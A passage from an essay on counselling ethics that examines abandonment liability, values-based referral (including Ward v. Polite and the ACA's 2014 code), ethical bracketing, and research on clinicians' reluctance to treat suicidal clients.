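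Insurance data give a rough idea of what counsellors get into trouble for. Freeman summarises the CNA and HPSO's *Counselor Professional Liability Exposure Claim Report* (2024), in which matters involving counsellors' licences rose from 2,082 in the 2019 dataset to 4,080 in the 2024 one. The leading allegations were sexual misconduct, failure to maintain professional standards and breach of confidentiality, together making up 34.6% of the total. Abandonment is not among them, though a badly handled ending could fall under professional standards. According to the American Board of Professional Psychology's *Time to Say Goodbye* (2025), however, abandonment is the most common complaint from clients when the psychologist ends therapy. Clients seem to make the accusation often but seldom win on it in court.

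### What a practitioner can say in defence

A practitioner accused of abandonment has the simplest defence when the client was the one who left. Barnett (2016), in *6 Strategies for Ethical Termination of Psychotherapy*, writes that a client suddenly dropping out is not abandonment, though he still recommends contacting the client to suggest further help. There are exceptions, such as when a psychotic patient who is planning violence fires his therapist. Psychiatric Times calls such a dismissal "incompetent" and holds that it does not release the therapist from responsibility.

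Non-payment is a good defence if the practitioner has given fair warning and the client is not in crisis. Younggren argues that practitioners don't have to work for free except in emergencies. Psychiatric Times broadly agrees but cautions that courts, "especially juries", expect some generosity toward patients in crisis. Budge's patient, for example, owed money too, but a jury would still sympathise with him.

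Writers disagree about what therapists owe patients who threaten them. Younggren thinks a therapist whose safety is threatened, or whose patient sues, may have no obligation except to stop. Psychiatric Times advises managing even a patient who has attacked the therapist in a way that "avoids the appearance of abandonment". The article is about avoiding lawsuits, which may explain its caution. The American Board of Professional Psychology suggests a sensible compromise in which the endangered psychologist puts the referral and a summary of the work in a letter. This takes little effort, and the two don't have to meet.

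A clinician may also stop treatment that, in their professional judgement, no longer serves the client, even if the client disagrees. Barnett and Coffman cite two Kansas rulings from the 1960s for this principle, *Capps v. Valk* and *Collins v. Meeker*. The clinician must still give the client notice and a chance to find someone else.

Psychiatric Times reports that when treatment ends because a health plan stops paying, the clinician may still be the one who gets sued. In *Wickline v. State of California*, the state's health programme refused to fund a longer hospital stay. The patient went home, developed gangrene and lost her leg. The appeal court held that her doctor remained responsible for her care and should have argued harder for the longer stay.

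Barnett reports a more general argument that Younggren and three colleagues made in 2011. They argued that clients also have responsibilities, which they accept when they sign the consent agreement at the start. If the client's own conduct makes further treatment impossible, a practitioner who ends it has not abandoned the client. This argument has some merit, because therapy needs the client's cooperation. A client who lies to the therapist, refuses every recommendation and never pays can hardly complain that the therapist gave up.

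But many of the ways clients break the agreement are also symptoms. A depressed client misses appointments because she can't get out of bed, and an addicted client turns up drunk. The practitioner also writes the agreement. The American Board of Professional Psychology suggests that it list the grounds on which the psychologist is free to leave, including the client's inability to pay or arriving on drugs, and a change in the psychologist's own workload or hours. A client who signs that on a first visit has little idea what she will need eight sessions later. The argument works well for threats and for bills a client could pay but won't, but not when the broken promise is part of the problem the client came with. In those cases, the practitioner should at least have tried to treat the behaviour before leaving.

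### Declining at the door

In the December before Ellen Marshall's first visit, her mother and sister visited Klebanov's new office and told him she had suicidal tendencies. He said he could not see her until January, and that if she was suicidal they should take her to a hospital. If he had said he was not taking patients, her family would have had almost no basis for an abandonment claim. Because he saw her once in January, he faced a wrongful death suit after she died in February.

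Abandonment claims are unfounded without an existing relationship, according to MDedge's *How to avoid abandonment claims when terminating care*. The American Psychiatric Association's ethical principles likewise let psychiatrists choose whom to serve, except in emergencies. The Trust advises psychologists who decline someone at intake to tell them promptly, explain why and suggest referrals, and considers brief counselling enough.

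PRMS warns that a court may find a treatment relationship if the patient reasonably believed there was one, and that writing a prescription is strong evidence of one. It advises telling people, when they book and again when they arrive, that the first visit is only an evaluation. Agreeing to only a limited role can limit a doctor's liability. In *Brandt v. Grubin*, a 1974 New Jersey case, a doctor acting as a consultant gave a patient medication and recommended a psychiatrist, and the patient then died by suicide. The court held that the doctor had finished the job he was engaged to do.

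Discrimination law limits therapists' freedom to decline clients. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers the private offices of health care providers, and severe depression can count as a disability. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), a dentist had refused to fill a cavity in his office for a woman with HIV, and the US Supreme Court held that her infection was a disability even though she had no symptoms. Therapists may refer a disabled caller elsewhere if the treatment is outside their specialty and they would refer anyone else who needed it. A blanket refusal to see people with a psychiatric diagnosis is much riskier legally. Other federal and state laws forbid refusals based on race, religion and similar grounds. These laws don't protect callers who are turned away only because they are difficult or poor, and discrimination is very hard to prove when a therapist falsely claims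 to be full.

The law has good reason to treat an accepted client differently from a caller, because the client has come to rely on the practitioner. But the difference also gives counsellors an incentive to turn away callers who seem high-risk. Imagine that one counsellor learns on the telephone that a caller once attempted suicide, and declines to see her after two minutes. Another accepts her, helps her for eight sessions, and then ends the work clumsily. Only the second counsellor could lose a lawsuit for abandonment, despite probably having done her more good.

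The expected cost of accepting a high-risk client may be modest. CNA and HPSO put the average cost of a liability claim against a counsellor at $157,492. If one high-risk client in 200 brought such a claim (an invented figure), the expected cost would be about $790 per client, most of which insurance would cover. But a counsellor with another caller waiting for the slot loses no income by declining, and a slightly frightened counsellor could notice this without being callous.

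Accepting a client adds less legal risk than a worried practitioner might think, because someone who accepts a client and later ends the work properly is also fairly safe. But ending it properly can be difficult. Psychiatric News' *Ensuring a Smooth Termination Process Reduces Risk of Abandonment Claims* (2024) reports that most states require at least 30 days' written notice, and recommends at least three referrals. The American Psychiatric Association points out that few psychiatrists are taking new patients or accept insurance. Where that is so, taking on a risky client may mean keeping her for years, which gives a practitioner another reason to decline at the start.

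### Staying too long

Fear of an abandonment claim can also lead a practitioner to keep treating a client after the work has stopped helping. Younggren worried about clinicians who stay in unproductive, hostile treatment because they think they are forbidden to leave. "You can stop seeing anyone, it is how you do it that is key," he wrote. Schoener called the underlying fear "litigiphobia".

Psychiatric Times' *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* describes one such treatment, a composite of real cases. A depressed patient, Ms J, tells her psychiatrist, Dr S, that she prays he will never abandon her, and he repeatedly promises that he won't. Over time he agrees to run over the hour, visit her at home, and drink her wine. He thinks of stopping but carries on because she is so sensitive to abandonment. When he finally writes to end the treatment, offering three more sessions and a month's medication,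 she threatens him with lawsuits and reminds him of his promise. Vanity and a wish to rescue her influenced him as much as fear did. An early, well-handled referral would not have been abandonment, and it would have spared them both most of this.

Continuing a treatment that doesn't help can also create legal trouble. Rafael Osheroff, a doctor with major depression, spent months at the Chestnut Lodge hospital in talk therapy that did not help. Other psychiatrists then gave him antidepressants, and he improved quickly. He sued the hospital, which settled. His complaint was more about the wrong treatment than about the hospital's failure to let him go, but a practitioner who keeps a client they aren't helping, for fear of an abandonment claim, takes a similar risk.

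The client loses more than the practitioner does. She pays for sessions that don't work and may conclude that nothing will. She is unlikely to look for someone better while she still has a therapist. A lawsuit over that loss would be hard to win, because she would have to show that another therapist would have helped her.

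## Referral for lack of skill and referral for conflicting values

A practitioner who gives proper notice and finds the client another practitioner still needs an acceptable reason for leaving. The ACA accepts lack of skill. It is much less willing to accept a values-based referral, which a practitioner makes because the client's aims or conduct conflict with the practitioner's moral or religious beliefs. A federal lawsuit dealt with whether the ACA's code allowed such referrals before 2014. Part of the difficulty is that the two reasons overlap, since a counsellor who strongly disapproves of what a client wants may also be bad at helping him get it.

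### Julea Ward's third client

Julea Ward was a high school teacher in suburban Detroit when she began a master's degree in counselling at Eastern Michigan University in 2006. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in her appeal, *Ward v. Polite* (2012), she had a 3.91 grade average when she took the practicum in early 2009. In this course, students counsel real clients under supervision.

Ward's first two clients caused no difficulty. The third wanted help with a same-sex relationship. Ward believed that as a Christian she could not affirm it, so she called her supervisor, Yvonne Callaway, before the first session. She asked whether to see the man and refer him only if the conversation required her to affirm the relationship, or to have the clinic reassign him at once. Callaway reassigned the client, who never met Ward or learned what she had asked.

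Callaway then began a review that ended in a hearing before a committee of three professors and a student. Ward told them that she had no problem counselling gay clients as long as she did not have to affirm their sexual orientation, and asked to refer those who wanted advice about relationships. She also objected to affirming heterosexual clients' affairs. The committee decided unanimously that she had broken the ACA's code by imposing her values and discriminating on grounds of sexual orientation, and it expelled her.

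Ward sued, arguing that a public university had punished her for her speech and religion. In July 2010 Judge George Steeh ruled for the university without a trial in the case, then called *Ward v. Wilbanks*. He accepted the ACA's account of its own code and held that the university had enforced a neutral course requirement.

### What the appeal court decided

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Michigan and three other states, reversed that ruling in January 2012. The three judges held only that a reasonable jury could find for Ward, which meant that the case could not be decided against her without a trial. *In ‘Ward v. Polite,’ Sixth Circuit Reaches Right Result*, from the free-speech group FIRE, explains that the judges had to read the disputed facts in her favour at that stage. On that reading, the professors could have expelled her out of hostility to her faith and used the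 ethics code as a pretext.

The judges found a good deal of evidence for this. The university said it barred practicum students from referring any client, but it could not produce a written rule, and its student manual had a chapter on referrals. It had once let a grieving student avoid counselling a grieving client. At the hearing, one professor asked Ward whether she thought her "brand of Christianity" was superior to that of other Christians, and another engaged her in what he called a theological bout.

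But the judges also refused to decide the case in Ward's favour. Several professors and administrators had testified that the ban on referrals was real, and a jury might believe them. The court therefore left a jury to decide whether the ban existed before Ward made her request, and why the professors expelled her. The parties settled out of court, so no jury decided either question.

The ruling did not give counsellors a constitutional right to refer gay clients. Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who wrote it, accepted that a public university may make students follow an anti-discrimination rule if it applies the rule to all of them alike. But Eastern Michigan University acknowledged that counsellors could turn away clients who couldn't pay, and could decline to help terminally ill clients explore their end-of-life options. A government body that allows secular exceptions like these but not religious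 ones has to meet a much stricter constitutional test, and the university did not claim to meet it.

Six weeks earlier, in a case that looked similar, a different appeal court had ruled against Jennifer Keeton, who was studying to be a school counsellor at Augusta State University in Georgia. According to the Student Press Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit applies Hazelwood, turns aside Georgia college student’s claim* (2011), she had said that if a student told her he was gay, she would counsel him that homosexuality is "not okay". The faculty required her to complete a remediation plan before she could counsel anyone. The plan included studying LGBT-affirming material, spending more time with gay people and writing about how this affected her beliefs, according to her lawyers' summary, the Center for Academic Freedom's *Keeton v. Anderson-Wiley*. She asked for an order stopping the university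 from dismissing her if she refused. The courts denied it, her suit later failed, and the university expelled her.

Sutton thought the two decisions were compatible. Keeton wanted to tell gay clients that they were wrong and try to change them, which everyone agreed would break the ACA's code, whereas Ward wanted to refer them to another counsellor. The best argument for values-based referral is that if a counsellor really can't keep her beliefs out of her work, her client is better off with someone else. It doesn't follow that such a person should qualify as a counsellor, which was the question that worried the ACA.

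### Kaplan's three questions

David Kaplan, the ACA's chief professional officer, was the university's expert witness. He later turned his testimony into an article setting out the association's official position (Kaplan, 2014). He organised the article around three questions.

Kaplan first asked whether a counsellor may refuse a gay client because of her own values, and answered unequivocally that she may not. The 2005 code listed sexual orientation alongside race, religion and disability in the same sentence forbidding discrimination. Kaplan compared Ward to a counsellor who turns away a Black client because she disapproves of mixed-race couples. Ward maintained that she objected to discussing gay relationships and would gladly see the same person about anything else. The American Counseling Association (2011) had already argued, in a brief to the appeal court, that refusing to discuss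 gay relationships is itself discrimination.

The appeal judges sided with Ward on this point, writing that the rule surely doesn't require a Muslim counsellor to tell a Jewish client that the client's religious beliefs are correct. That is true, but it proves less than they thought. If the counsellor referred every Jewish client who wanted to talk about their faith, most people would call it discrimination, even if the counsellor willingly treated the same clients for insomnia.

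Kaplan's second question was whether counsellors may refer whenever they wish. The 2005 code barred them from taking on or continuing with a client if they found an "inability to be of professional assistance". Ward argued that her beliefs made her unable to help this man. Kaplan replied that she was describing unwillingness, not inability. A counsellor who has never treated an eating disorder lacks a skill and should refer, but one who is merely uncomfortable with a client should get supervision so that she can continue. He added that referral is a last resort, because the client may experience it as abandonment.

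The distinction is a good one, but the ACA did not hold to it completely. It wrote in its brief that inability "primarily" means a lack of skill or experience, and it conceded that, according to the literature Ward relied on, some differences of values are so "arresting" that a counsellor cannot help. It also accepted that a supervisor might excuse a student from seeing a bereaved client, at least for a time, if the student's mother had just died. That student has the skill, in a sense, but can't use it. Someone defending Ward could fairly ask why conviction can't disable a counsellor in the same way. The ACA's best answer is probably that grief passes and affects one student at a time, whereas Ward proposed to turn away a class of clients throughout her career.

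Both sides also cited the clause on dying clients. The 2005 code let counsellors choose whether to work with terminally ill people who wanted to explore their end-of-life options. The court read this as one application of a general permission to refer over values. Kaplan read it as an exception to a rule against such referrals, because the drafters would not have needed a special permission if a general one already existed. Kaplan's reading fits the text better, but it doesn't answer the constitutional argument against the university, which depends only on the exception existing. Steeh had thought the exception harmless because counsellors of any faith, or none, could use it.

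Common practice also supported Ward's position. One of her textbooks cited a survey in which about 40 percent of counsellors said they had referred a client over a conflict about sexual values. The judges noticed that Kaplan himself had said elsewhere that many counsellors will refer "at the drop of a hat". The ACA replied that if the practice had ever been that common, students needed the teaching even more. That is a fair point about what counsellors should do, but it weakens the claim that the code had always been clear.

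The third question was when a person becomes a client. Ward's lawyers pointed out that she had never met the man, and that by the clinic's own rules the relationship began at the first meeting. Kaplan held that duties start when someone asks for help. He relied on a legal handbook published by the ACA, whose "simple and safe answer" is that anyone who seeks counselling is a client. That sounds more like advice on staying out of trouble than a definition. In his own example, a counsellor who doesn't accept a caller's insurance owes the caller a referral to someone who does. So Kaplan shows that a counsellor owes a caller some help, but he needs his answers to the first two questions to show that she owes the caller an appointment. He also called Ward's refusal abandonment, which goes well beyond the legal meaning.

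### What the client gains and loses

The case for letting Ward refer rests partly on the client's interests. A man who wants help with his relationship needs a counsellor who wants it to go well, or at least doesn't think it sinful. He might notice her hesitate slightly when he mentions his partner, and a counsellor who is busy suppressing a reaction isn't listening properly. The appeal judges thought that Ward's client had "perhaps" received better counselling than she could have given him. Making her counsel him to teach her a lesson would have put her training ahead of his needs.

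The American Counseling Association's brief argued the opposite by describing how referral affects clients. A man who writes on an intake form that he is gay, and is then passed to another counsellor, may guess why. If the receptionist explains that the other counsellor "specialises" in homosexuality, he may conclude that he has a rare disorder. A counsellor also cannot screen for the topic in advance, because neither she nor the client knows what will come up. The brief describes a woman who is deciding whether to come out to her family. After coming to trust her counsellor, she raises the subject and learns that it is off limits. The ACA wrote that the counsellor has in effect told her to go back into the closet and stay there.

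These arguments mostly concern different clients. Ward's client lost almost nothing, because a supervisor quietly moved him to another student in the same clinic before the first session. The woman in the ACA's example loses a great deal because, like Dana, she would stop getting help as soon as she confided in her counsellor. The harm therefore depends heavily on timing and on whether other counsellors are available. If only one counsellor is within reach, even an early and tactful refusal leaves the client with nobody.

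Neither the court nor the ACA cited any research on how clients fare after a values-based referral. The judges guessed that the client did better elsewhere, and the ACA guessed that he might feel rejected. Both guesses are reasonable. If anything, the ACA's concern applies more widely, because a profession has to write rules for all its members, and most of them don't have a supervisor who can reassign a client without the client knowing.

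### The 2014 clause and the word "solely"

The ACA responded to the court by changing its code in 2014. It dropped the end-of-life exception and added a clause on values. *Values in the Counseling Profession* (Jiggins and Asempapa, 2016) quotes the clause in full. Counsellors must not refer "prospective and current clients" based "solely" on the counsellor's own values, attitudes, beliefs and behaviours, and must seek training where they risk imposing their values on clients. The word "prospective" puts Kaplan's third answer into the code. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), the Christian legal organisation that represented Ward, tells religious counsellors that the ACA added these limits following her case.

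The word "solely" makes the clause easier to defend but also easier to avoid. Counsellors often have several reasons for a referral, some of them good. For example, a counsellor might object to a couple's open marriage but also have a full diary and no experience of couples work. Her values are not her sole reason, so on a literal reading the clause doesn't apply to her, however much they influenced her. Hardly any referral would then break the rule, because a counsellor can nearly always find a second reason.

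On a stricter reading, it matters whether she would have referred the couple even if she hadn't disapproved. If she would also have sent a conventionally married couple to someone trained in couples work, her disapproval made no difference and she has done nothing wrong. If she would have kept the married couple and read up on couples work, she made the referral because of her values. The ACA's text doesn't settle which reading is correct, but the stricter one fits the purpose of the clause much better.

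Jiggins and Asempapa describe a real case that is hard to classify as either a lack of skill or a conflict of values. A trainee at a mental health agency in the Midwest told her supervisor that she would rather not work with people charged with sex crimes. The supervisor saw a possible breach of the values clause and asked more questions. She learned that the trainee had worked well with a youth who had abused a younger child, and that her difficulty was with adult men who had committed rape. The trainee was a survivor of sexual assault and was in counselling for it. She also practised a form of therapy that depends on unconditional positive regard for the client, which she did not think she could offer these men.

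Her reluctance was partly moral, partly the result of an injury, and partly a matter of skill. Jiggins and Asempapa first class her request as an ethical violation, but the supervisor eventually granted it. The supervisor gave her reading on the subject, monitored her progress, and assigned her no adult male sex offenders in the meantime. That seems right, because a rigid reading of the clause would have required a frightened trainee to counsel a man who needed someone to take his treatment seriously.

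### Tennessee's law

Tennessee's legislature, by contrast, passed a law in 2016 that lets counsellors and therapists refuse to work with a client on "goals, outcomes, or behaviors" that conflict with their "sincerely held principles". These principles need not be religious. A client cannot sue over such a refusal, and the state cannot prosecute it. The ACA opposed the law and moved its 2017 conference out of Nashville.

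Tennessee was also among the 19 of 52 American jurisdictions that Webster University (2019) listed as having adopted the ACA's code into their licensing rules. The code forbids counsellors from referring a client solely over values, but a Tennessee statute protects those who do, so the ACA could expel a counsellor for a referral that the state allows.

The statute protects the counsellor only if she coordinates a referral to someone who will provide the counselling, and it does not apply when the client is in imminent danger of harming themselves or others. The referral condition arguably requires more of her than the ACA's code, which a list of names may satisfy. So a gay client in Tennessee has less protection against being turned away, but possibly a better claim to an actual replacement. That claim would help little in a small town where the next counsellor holds the same principles.

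### Whether *Chiles v. Salazar* changes anything

The First Amendment restrains governments, so the ACA, a private association, may discipline its members for values-based referrals however courts rule on speech. State licensing boards and public universities have had a weaker legal basis for such discipline since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026.

Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the ban, as applied to her, restricts speech based on viewpoint, because she may help a gay client accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that laws rarely pass.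 SCOTUSblog reported that the Court had strongly hinted the ban would fail.

The case was not about referral, but a rule against turning clients away looks safer than Colorado's ban because it governs whom a counsellor sees rather than what she tells them. It is also neutral on its face, since it stops an atheist from dropping a devout client just as it stops a Christian from dropping a gay one. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that viewpoint-neutral rules on what health professionals say would raise "a different and more difficult question", which the Court left open. The majority also distinguished malpractice suits because a plaintiff has to prove an injury, and that should protect most abandonment claims. Justice Jackson was less sure, and her dissent, quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, warned that therapies consisting only of speech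 might become "effectively unregulatable", even through malpractice law.

But a counsellor in Ward's position now has a stronger argument, because the Court has held that what a talk therapist says to clients is speech, whatever the state calls it. If a state board forbids her to refer a client and also expects her to affirm his relationship, she can say that the state is making her express a view she rejects. She could add that the profession is not neutral in practice. The American Counseling Association's *Supreme Court Ruling in Chiles v. Salazar Poses Serious Threat* (2026) restates the code's ban on techniques that substantial evidence suggests are harmful, even if a client requests them. A counsellor must therefore refuse to help a client become straight, but may not refuse, solely because of her values, to help him be happily gay. The ACA would answer that the difference lies in the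 evidence of harm. This is a good answer in an ethics hearing but may be weaker before this Court.

A state board can probably still discipline a counsellor for dropping a client because of her own values. Its power to punish her for what she said, or declined to say, while counselling him is much less certain. State associations have told members that little has changed. The North Carolina Counseling Association's *Official Statement*, for example, reaffirms the association's commitment to the ACA's code.

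### Ethical bracketing

If a counsellor may not refer over values, she needs another way to handle the conflict. American counselling courses commonly teach ethical bracketing, which comes from Kocet and Herlihy's *Addressing Value‐based Conflicts within the Counseling Relationship* (2014). The textbook chapter *Value Conflicts in Counseling* defines it as the intentional separation of a counsellor's personal values from her professional ones. She keeps her beliefs but does not use them to steer the client.

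The counsellor starts by examining her own beliefs and where they come from, and by reading the ethics code and the literature on the client's problem. Training slides from UNAIDS's *Values Based Barriers to Effective Counseling of Adolescents* set out the remaining steps. She consults colleagues about good practice and gets supervision or further training on this particular conflict. If that isn't enough, she goes into counselling herself to find out what is stopping her from forming a working relationship with the client. The slides also suggest adding a second counsellor, with the client's consent, to offer the affirming care that the first finds difficult. This is a sensible middle course because the client gets a willing helper and keeps his current counsellor.

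Bracketing is part of the five-step Counselor Values-Based Conflict Model. An article in *TPC Journal V8, Issue 3* works through the model using a fictional counsellor in Washington State, Amy, who is religious and whose client, Frankie, is considering physician-assisted death.

Amy first decides that the conflict is personal rather than professional. She then explores the reasons for it and finds that she objects to assisted death itself and, separately, to Frankie's deciding alone, because she thinks families should make such choices together. In the third step, she brackets her values by talking to colleagues she trusts, and she may seek supervision, counselling, or support from people in her religious community. In the fourth, she lists what she could do. Referral is an option only if she lacks the competence to help Frankie, so she has to rule it out because her difficulty comes from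 her values. Finally, she checks that her plan serves Frankie's welfare.

Under the 2005 code, Amy could have declined. The ACA once thought cases like hers too hard on counsellors' consciences, and the appeal judges cited the same kind of case in Ward's favour.

The procedure gives Amy something to do besides leaving, and it may show her that part of her objection was about families, a part she can put aside more easily. Exploring the conflict before acting on it also guards against premature referral. But Kocet and Herlihy derived the model from practice, and a counsellor who follows every step may still be cold towards the client without noticing.

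Bracketing also suits some objectors better than others. It is meant to help a counsellor who worries that her beliefs will make her unfair to Frankie and wants to be rid of that bias. But another counsellor may think that helping Frankie plan this death is itself wrong. If she sets that belief aside while she works, she is doing what she thinks is wrong, and consultation doesn't change that.

Much then depends on what helping a client requires. Ward said that her professors had taught her that counsellors could talk to gay clients about nothing except affirming their relationships. If affirming meant telling a client that his relationship is morally good, she had a real grievance that bracketing could not have resolved. But the ACA seems to have meant something closer to helping him quarrel less with his partner without passing judgement, which would have asked much less of her than she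 feared. It told the court that counsellors do not have to affirm any and all values, only to work within the profession's ethics. If someone had explained this to Ward early on, there might have been less to dispute in court.

### When "I am not competent" means "I disapprove"

The 2014 code gives a counsellor who objects to a client a strong reason to describe the objection as a lack of skill. She has to keep seeing the client and seek training if she says her values are the problem, but the code directs her not to continue if she says she isn't competent.

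Suppose a counsellor has spent six sessions treating a man called Tom for panic attacks, and the attacks are becoming rarer. In the seventh, Tom mentions that his boyfriend is moving in. A week later the counsellor says he has no training in "LGBT issues" and gives Tom the number of a clinic across town. The counsellor may lack that training, but Tom came about panic attacks, and the treatment was working. The counsellor would presumably have continued it if Tom's girlfriend had been moving in. If Tom had instead disclosed an eating disorder, the counsellor would have faced a new problem that he might lack the skill to treat, and he would have had the same reason to refer Tom no matter who Tom lived with.

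This comparison catches the obvious cases, but it works less well for a counsellor whose values have made him incompetent. Someone who has avoided gay clients for fifteen years knows little about coming out late in life, or about families who stop calling. He is right that he can't help, and referring his current client may be the kindest option. But he caused his own incompetence, and he should take a course so that he doesn't keep referring such clients. The second half of the values clause, on training, therefore deals with his case better than the first half does.

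When a counsellor says he lacks the skill to help a client, nobody else is well placed to check. Lloyd-Hazlett, Airhart-Larraga and Purgason (2020), in *Critical Knowledge, Points of Confusion, and Training Recommendations for Client Referrals*, describe competence as counsellors' perceptions of their own skill, so a counsellor who wants to refer a client also judges whether the referral is necessary. In their survey of 104 counselling students, 83% of whom had already completed an ethics course, nearly a third said that student counsellors most need to know which referrals are appropriate. In an earlier interview study of ten students, some thought of competence as fixed and others as something that grows. A student who thinks it is fixed is likely to decide that she can't help clients whom she could learn to help.

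When a counsellor claims to lack the skill to help a client, a supervisor can ask which skill is missing, how long it would take to learn, and whether the client could safely wait or be seen under supervision in the meantime. Counsellors with a real gap can usually answer, while those who are presenting a conflict of values as a lack of skill tend to become vague. The same questions help to identify counsellors who want to refer a client because they find the client difficult and are afraid.

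These questions work only if the counsellor answers honestly, and Ward's case gave students little reason to do so. She told her supervisor exactly why she wanted the referral, and the university expelled her. A student who said she felt out of her depth with same-sex couples would more likely have received extra supervision. The trainee whom Jiggins and Asempapa describe was also honest, but her supervisor asked about her reasons before deciding whether she had broken a rule.

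## Referring difficult clients away to protect the practitioner

A self-protective referral is one a counsellor makes mainly to lower her own risk or discomfort. She may be afraid of the client but say, and sincerely believe, that she lacks the skill to help him. Often the counsellor feels uneasy, refers the client, feels better, and remembers the decision as a careful one. Few counsellors would consciously decide that their peace of mind matters more than a client's safety.

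### How relief makes the next referral likelier

*Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* (Becker-Haimes, Klein and colleagues, 2022) explains how anxiety can lead therapists away from good practice. It focuses mainly on therapists who avoid effective treatments that are unpleasant to deliver, such as exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear. The explanation comes from research on anxious patients. When a man who is afraid of dogs crosses the road to avoid one, he feels better at once, which makes him more likely to cross next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. Avoiding the dog also keeps him from learning that it was harmless.

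A therapist with a suicidal client can fall into the same cycle. When the client tells her he is suicidal, she fears that she will misjudge the danger and he will die, or that his family will sue her. If she also doubts that she can cope, she wants to escape. Becker-Haimes and colleagues describe therapists who then send clients to emergency rooms or crisis centres too readily. The therapist feels relief because somebody else is now watching the client, but she doesn't find out whether he could have gone home safely with a good safety plan (a written list of things to do and people to call in a crisis). She will be just as frightened of the next suicidal client, and she has learned that sending a client away relieves her fear.

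Fear can also affect therapists before they know a client is suicidal. Some never ask about suicide, or they ask in a way that invites a no, such as "you're not thinking about suicide, right?"

Knapp (2022) reports in *Helping Psychotherapists Adopt Productive Responses to Suicidal Patients* that some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they expect the therapist to overreact and hospitalise them. A therapist who panics when a client mentions suicide may therefore hear about it less often afterwards, and wrongly conclude that her clients are doing well.

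The evidence for this cycle is strongest for exposure therapy. Becker-Haimes and colleagues cite research in which therapists who felt more anxious while delivering it were more likely to stop too soon. They also describe a small randomised trial in which some therapists went through exposure themselves during training and others practised by role play. A month later, the therapists who had gone through exposure were using it more with patients. Anxiety therefore seems to be part of the cause. For referrals, the cycle is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

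Therapists may also want to escape from clients they dislike. Barzilay, Yaseen and colleagues (2018), in *Emotional Responses to Suicidal Patients*, asked 48 clinicians in New York to rate their feelings about 346 outpatients after a first meeting. The patients who provoked more negative feelings had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, at the time and a month later. Perhaps the clinicians sensed a danger they had not put into words, or perhaps their coldness did some harm. Either way, a therapist who badly wants to be rid of a client has a reason to assess that client's suicide risk more carefully. Most of these clinicians did not feel that way, though, and their distress averaged about 1 on a scale from 0 to 12.

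### What therapists say they would do with a suicidal client

Most studies of willingness to treat use vignettes, short descriptions of an invented patient. Each participant reads one version, which differs from the others in one or two details. Levi-Belz, Barzilay and colleagues (2020), in *To Treat or Not to Treat*, randomly gave 249 mental health professionals a description of either a suicidal patient or one with depressive symptoms. Those who read about the suicidal patient were less willing to treat the patient and more likely to refer. The effect varied with seniority and earlier training in suicide prevention, and young practitioners were especially reluctant.

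Aharon, Aisenberg-Shafran and Levi-Belz (2023), in *The effect of suicide severity and patient's age*, ran a more detailed version with 368 professionals in Israel, about a third of them still students. Each participant read about Ronen, a man in a personal crisis who was either 29 or 74. He was depressed in one version, was thinking about suicide and had a method in mind but no definite plan in another, and had survived an attempt three weeks earlier in a third. Participants rated how willing they were to treat him and how likely they were to refer him, on a scale up to 7.

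| Ronen's condition | Willingness to treat | Likelihood of referral |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 5.35 | 3.40 |
| Thinking about suicide | 4.80 | 3.81 |
| Recent attempt | 4.39 | 4.07 |

Participants were less willing to treat the man who had attempted suicide than the depressed man, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and rated themselves more likely to refer him, by about 0.45. These differences are moderate. The severity of Ronen's condition explained about 4% of the variation in the two ratings taken together, by the study's measure. Average willingness stayed above 4, the middle of the scale, even after an attempt, so the typical participant still leaned towards treating him.

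The article also gives 4.98 as the average likelihood of referral across all participants, which cannot be right if the three groups averaged 3.40, 3.81 and 4.07, so the comparison between groups is safer to rely on than any overall figure. Ronen's age made no difference on its own, but after an attempt participants were less willing to treat the old man than the young one.

In *To What Extent Are Therapists Willing to Treat Suicide-Loss Survivors* (2025), 413 Israeli professionals read about a bereaved client. The researchers varied the client's condition (no risk, depression or high suicide risk) and whether the loved one had died by suicide or in an accident. As the risk increased, the professionals were again less willing to treat the client and more inclined to refer them. The cause of the loved one's death made no significant difference, so the professionals were reacting to the client's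 own risk rather than to the subject of suicide. Those with training in suicide prevention were more willing to treat the client and felt more competent.

American psychologists answered similarly. In an experiment discussed in the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Evaluating and Improving Knowledge and Practices Around Suicide Assessment*, Groth and Boccio asked 86 licensed psychologists whether they would accept a new client into private practice. Some read about a client with current suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and others about a client with no obvious suicide risk. The psychologists were less willing to accept the suicidal client. Those who were reluctant worried more about their skills and training and had fewer services nearby to call on. Groth and Boccio also asked about fear of liability, but it is not among their main findings.

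### Fear of lawsuits or lack of skill

These experiments are therefore stronger evidence about competence than about lawsuits. Jobes and Barnett (2024), in *Evidence-based care for suicidality as an ethical and professional imperative*, put more weight on the law. They write that there is evidence that clinicians may avoid suicidal patients out of fear and concern about malpractice. If so, these clinicians overestimate the legal risk, at least outside hospitals. Knapp notes that lawsuits over outpatient suicides are rare, because courts understand that a therapist doesn't control what a patient does between sessions.

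A therapist's reported lack of skill may reflect fear. According to Becker-Haimes and colleagues, each time a therapist escapes a situation she fears, her low opinion of her own ability persists or gets worse. After several referrals made for this reason, she will sincerely report inadequate skills, whether or not she was competent to begin with. A questionnaire about perceived competence can't distinguish her from a colleague who doesn't know what to do.

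The findings on training are also weaker than they look. The researchers assigned the vignettes at random, but the professionals had mostly chosen or missed their training long before, and people who choose a course on suicide prevention may already be more willing to treat suicidal clients. Training may well teach people what to do without making them less afraid of doing it. Becker-Haimes and colleagues found that four years after Pennsylvania made such training compulsory for psychologists, about a third of those who answered a survey still reported high distress about working with suicidal patients, and fewer than 5% reported minimal distress.

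All of these studies measure what professionals say they would do with a stranger described on paper. Aharon and colleagues warn that intentions may not match conduct, and that participants may want to look good, which would hide some reluctance. But a real person in the room may be harder to refuse than Ronen. The invented patients were also all asking to start therapy, so the results apply better to new clients than to someone like Dana, whose counsellor had known her for eight sessions.

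### The survey in *Crisis*

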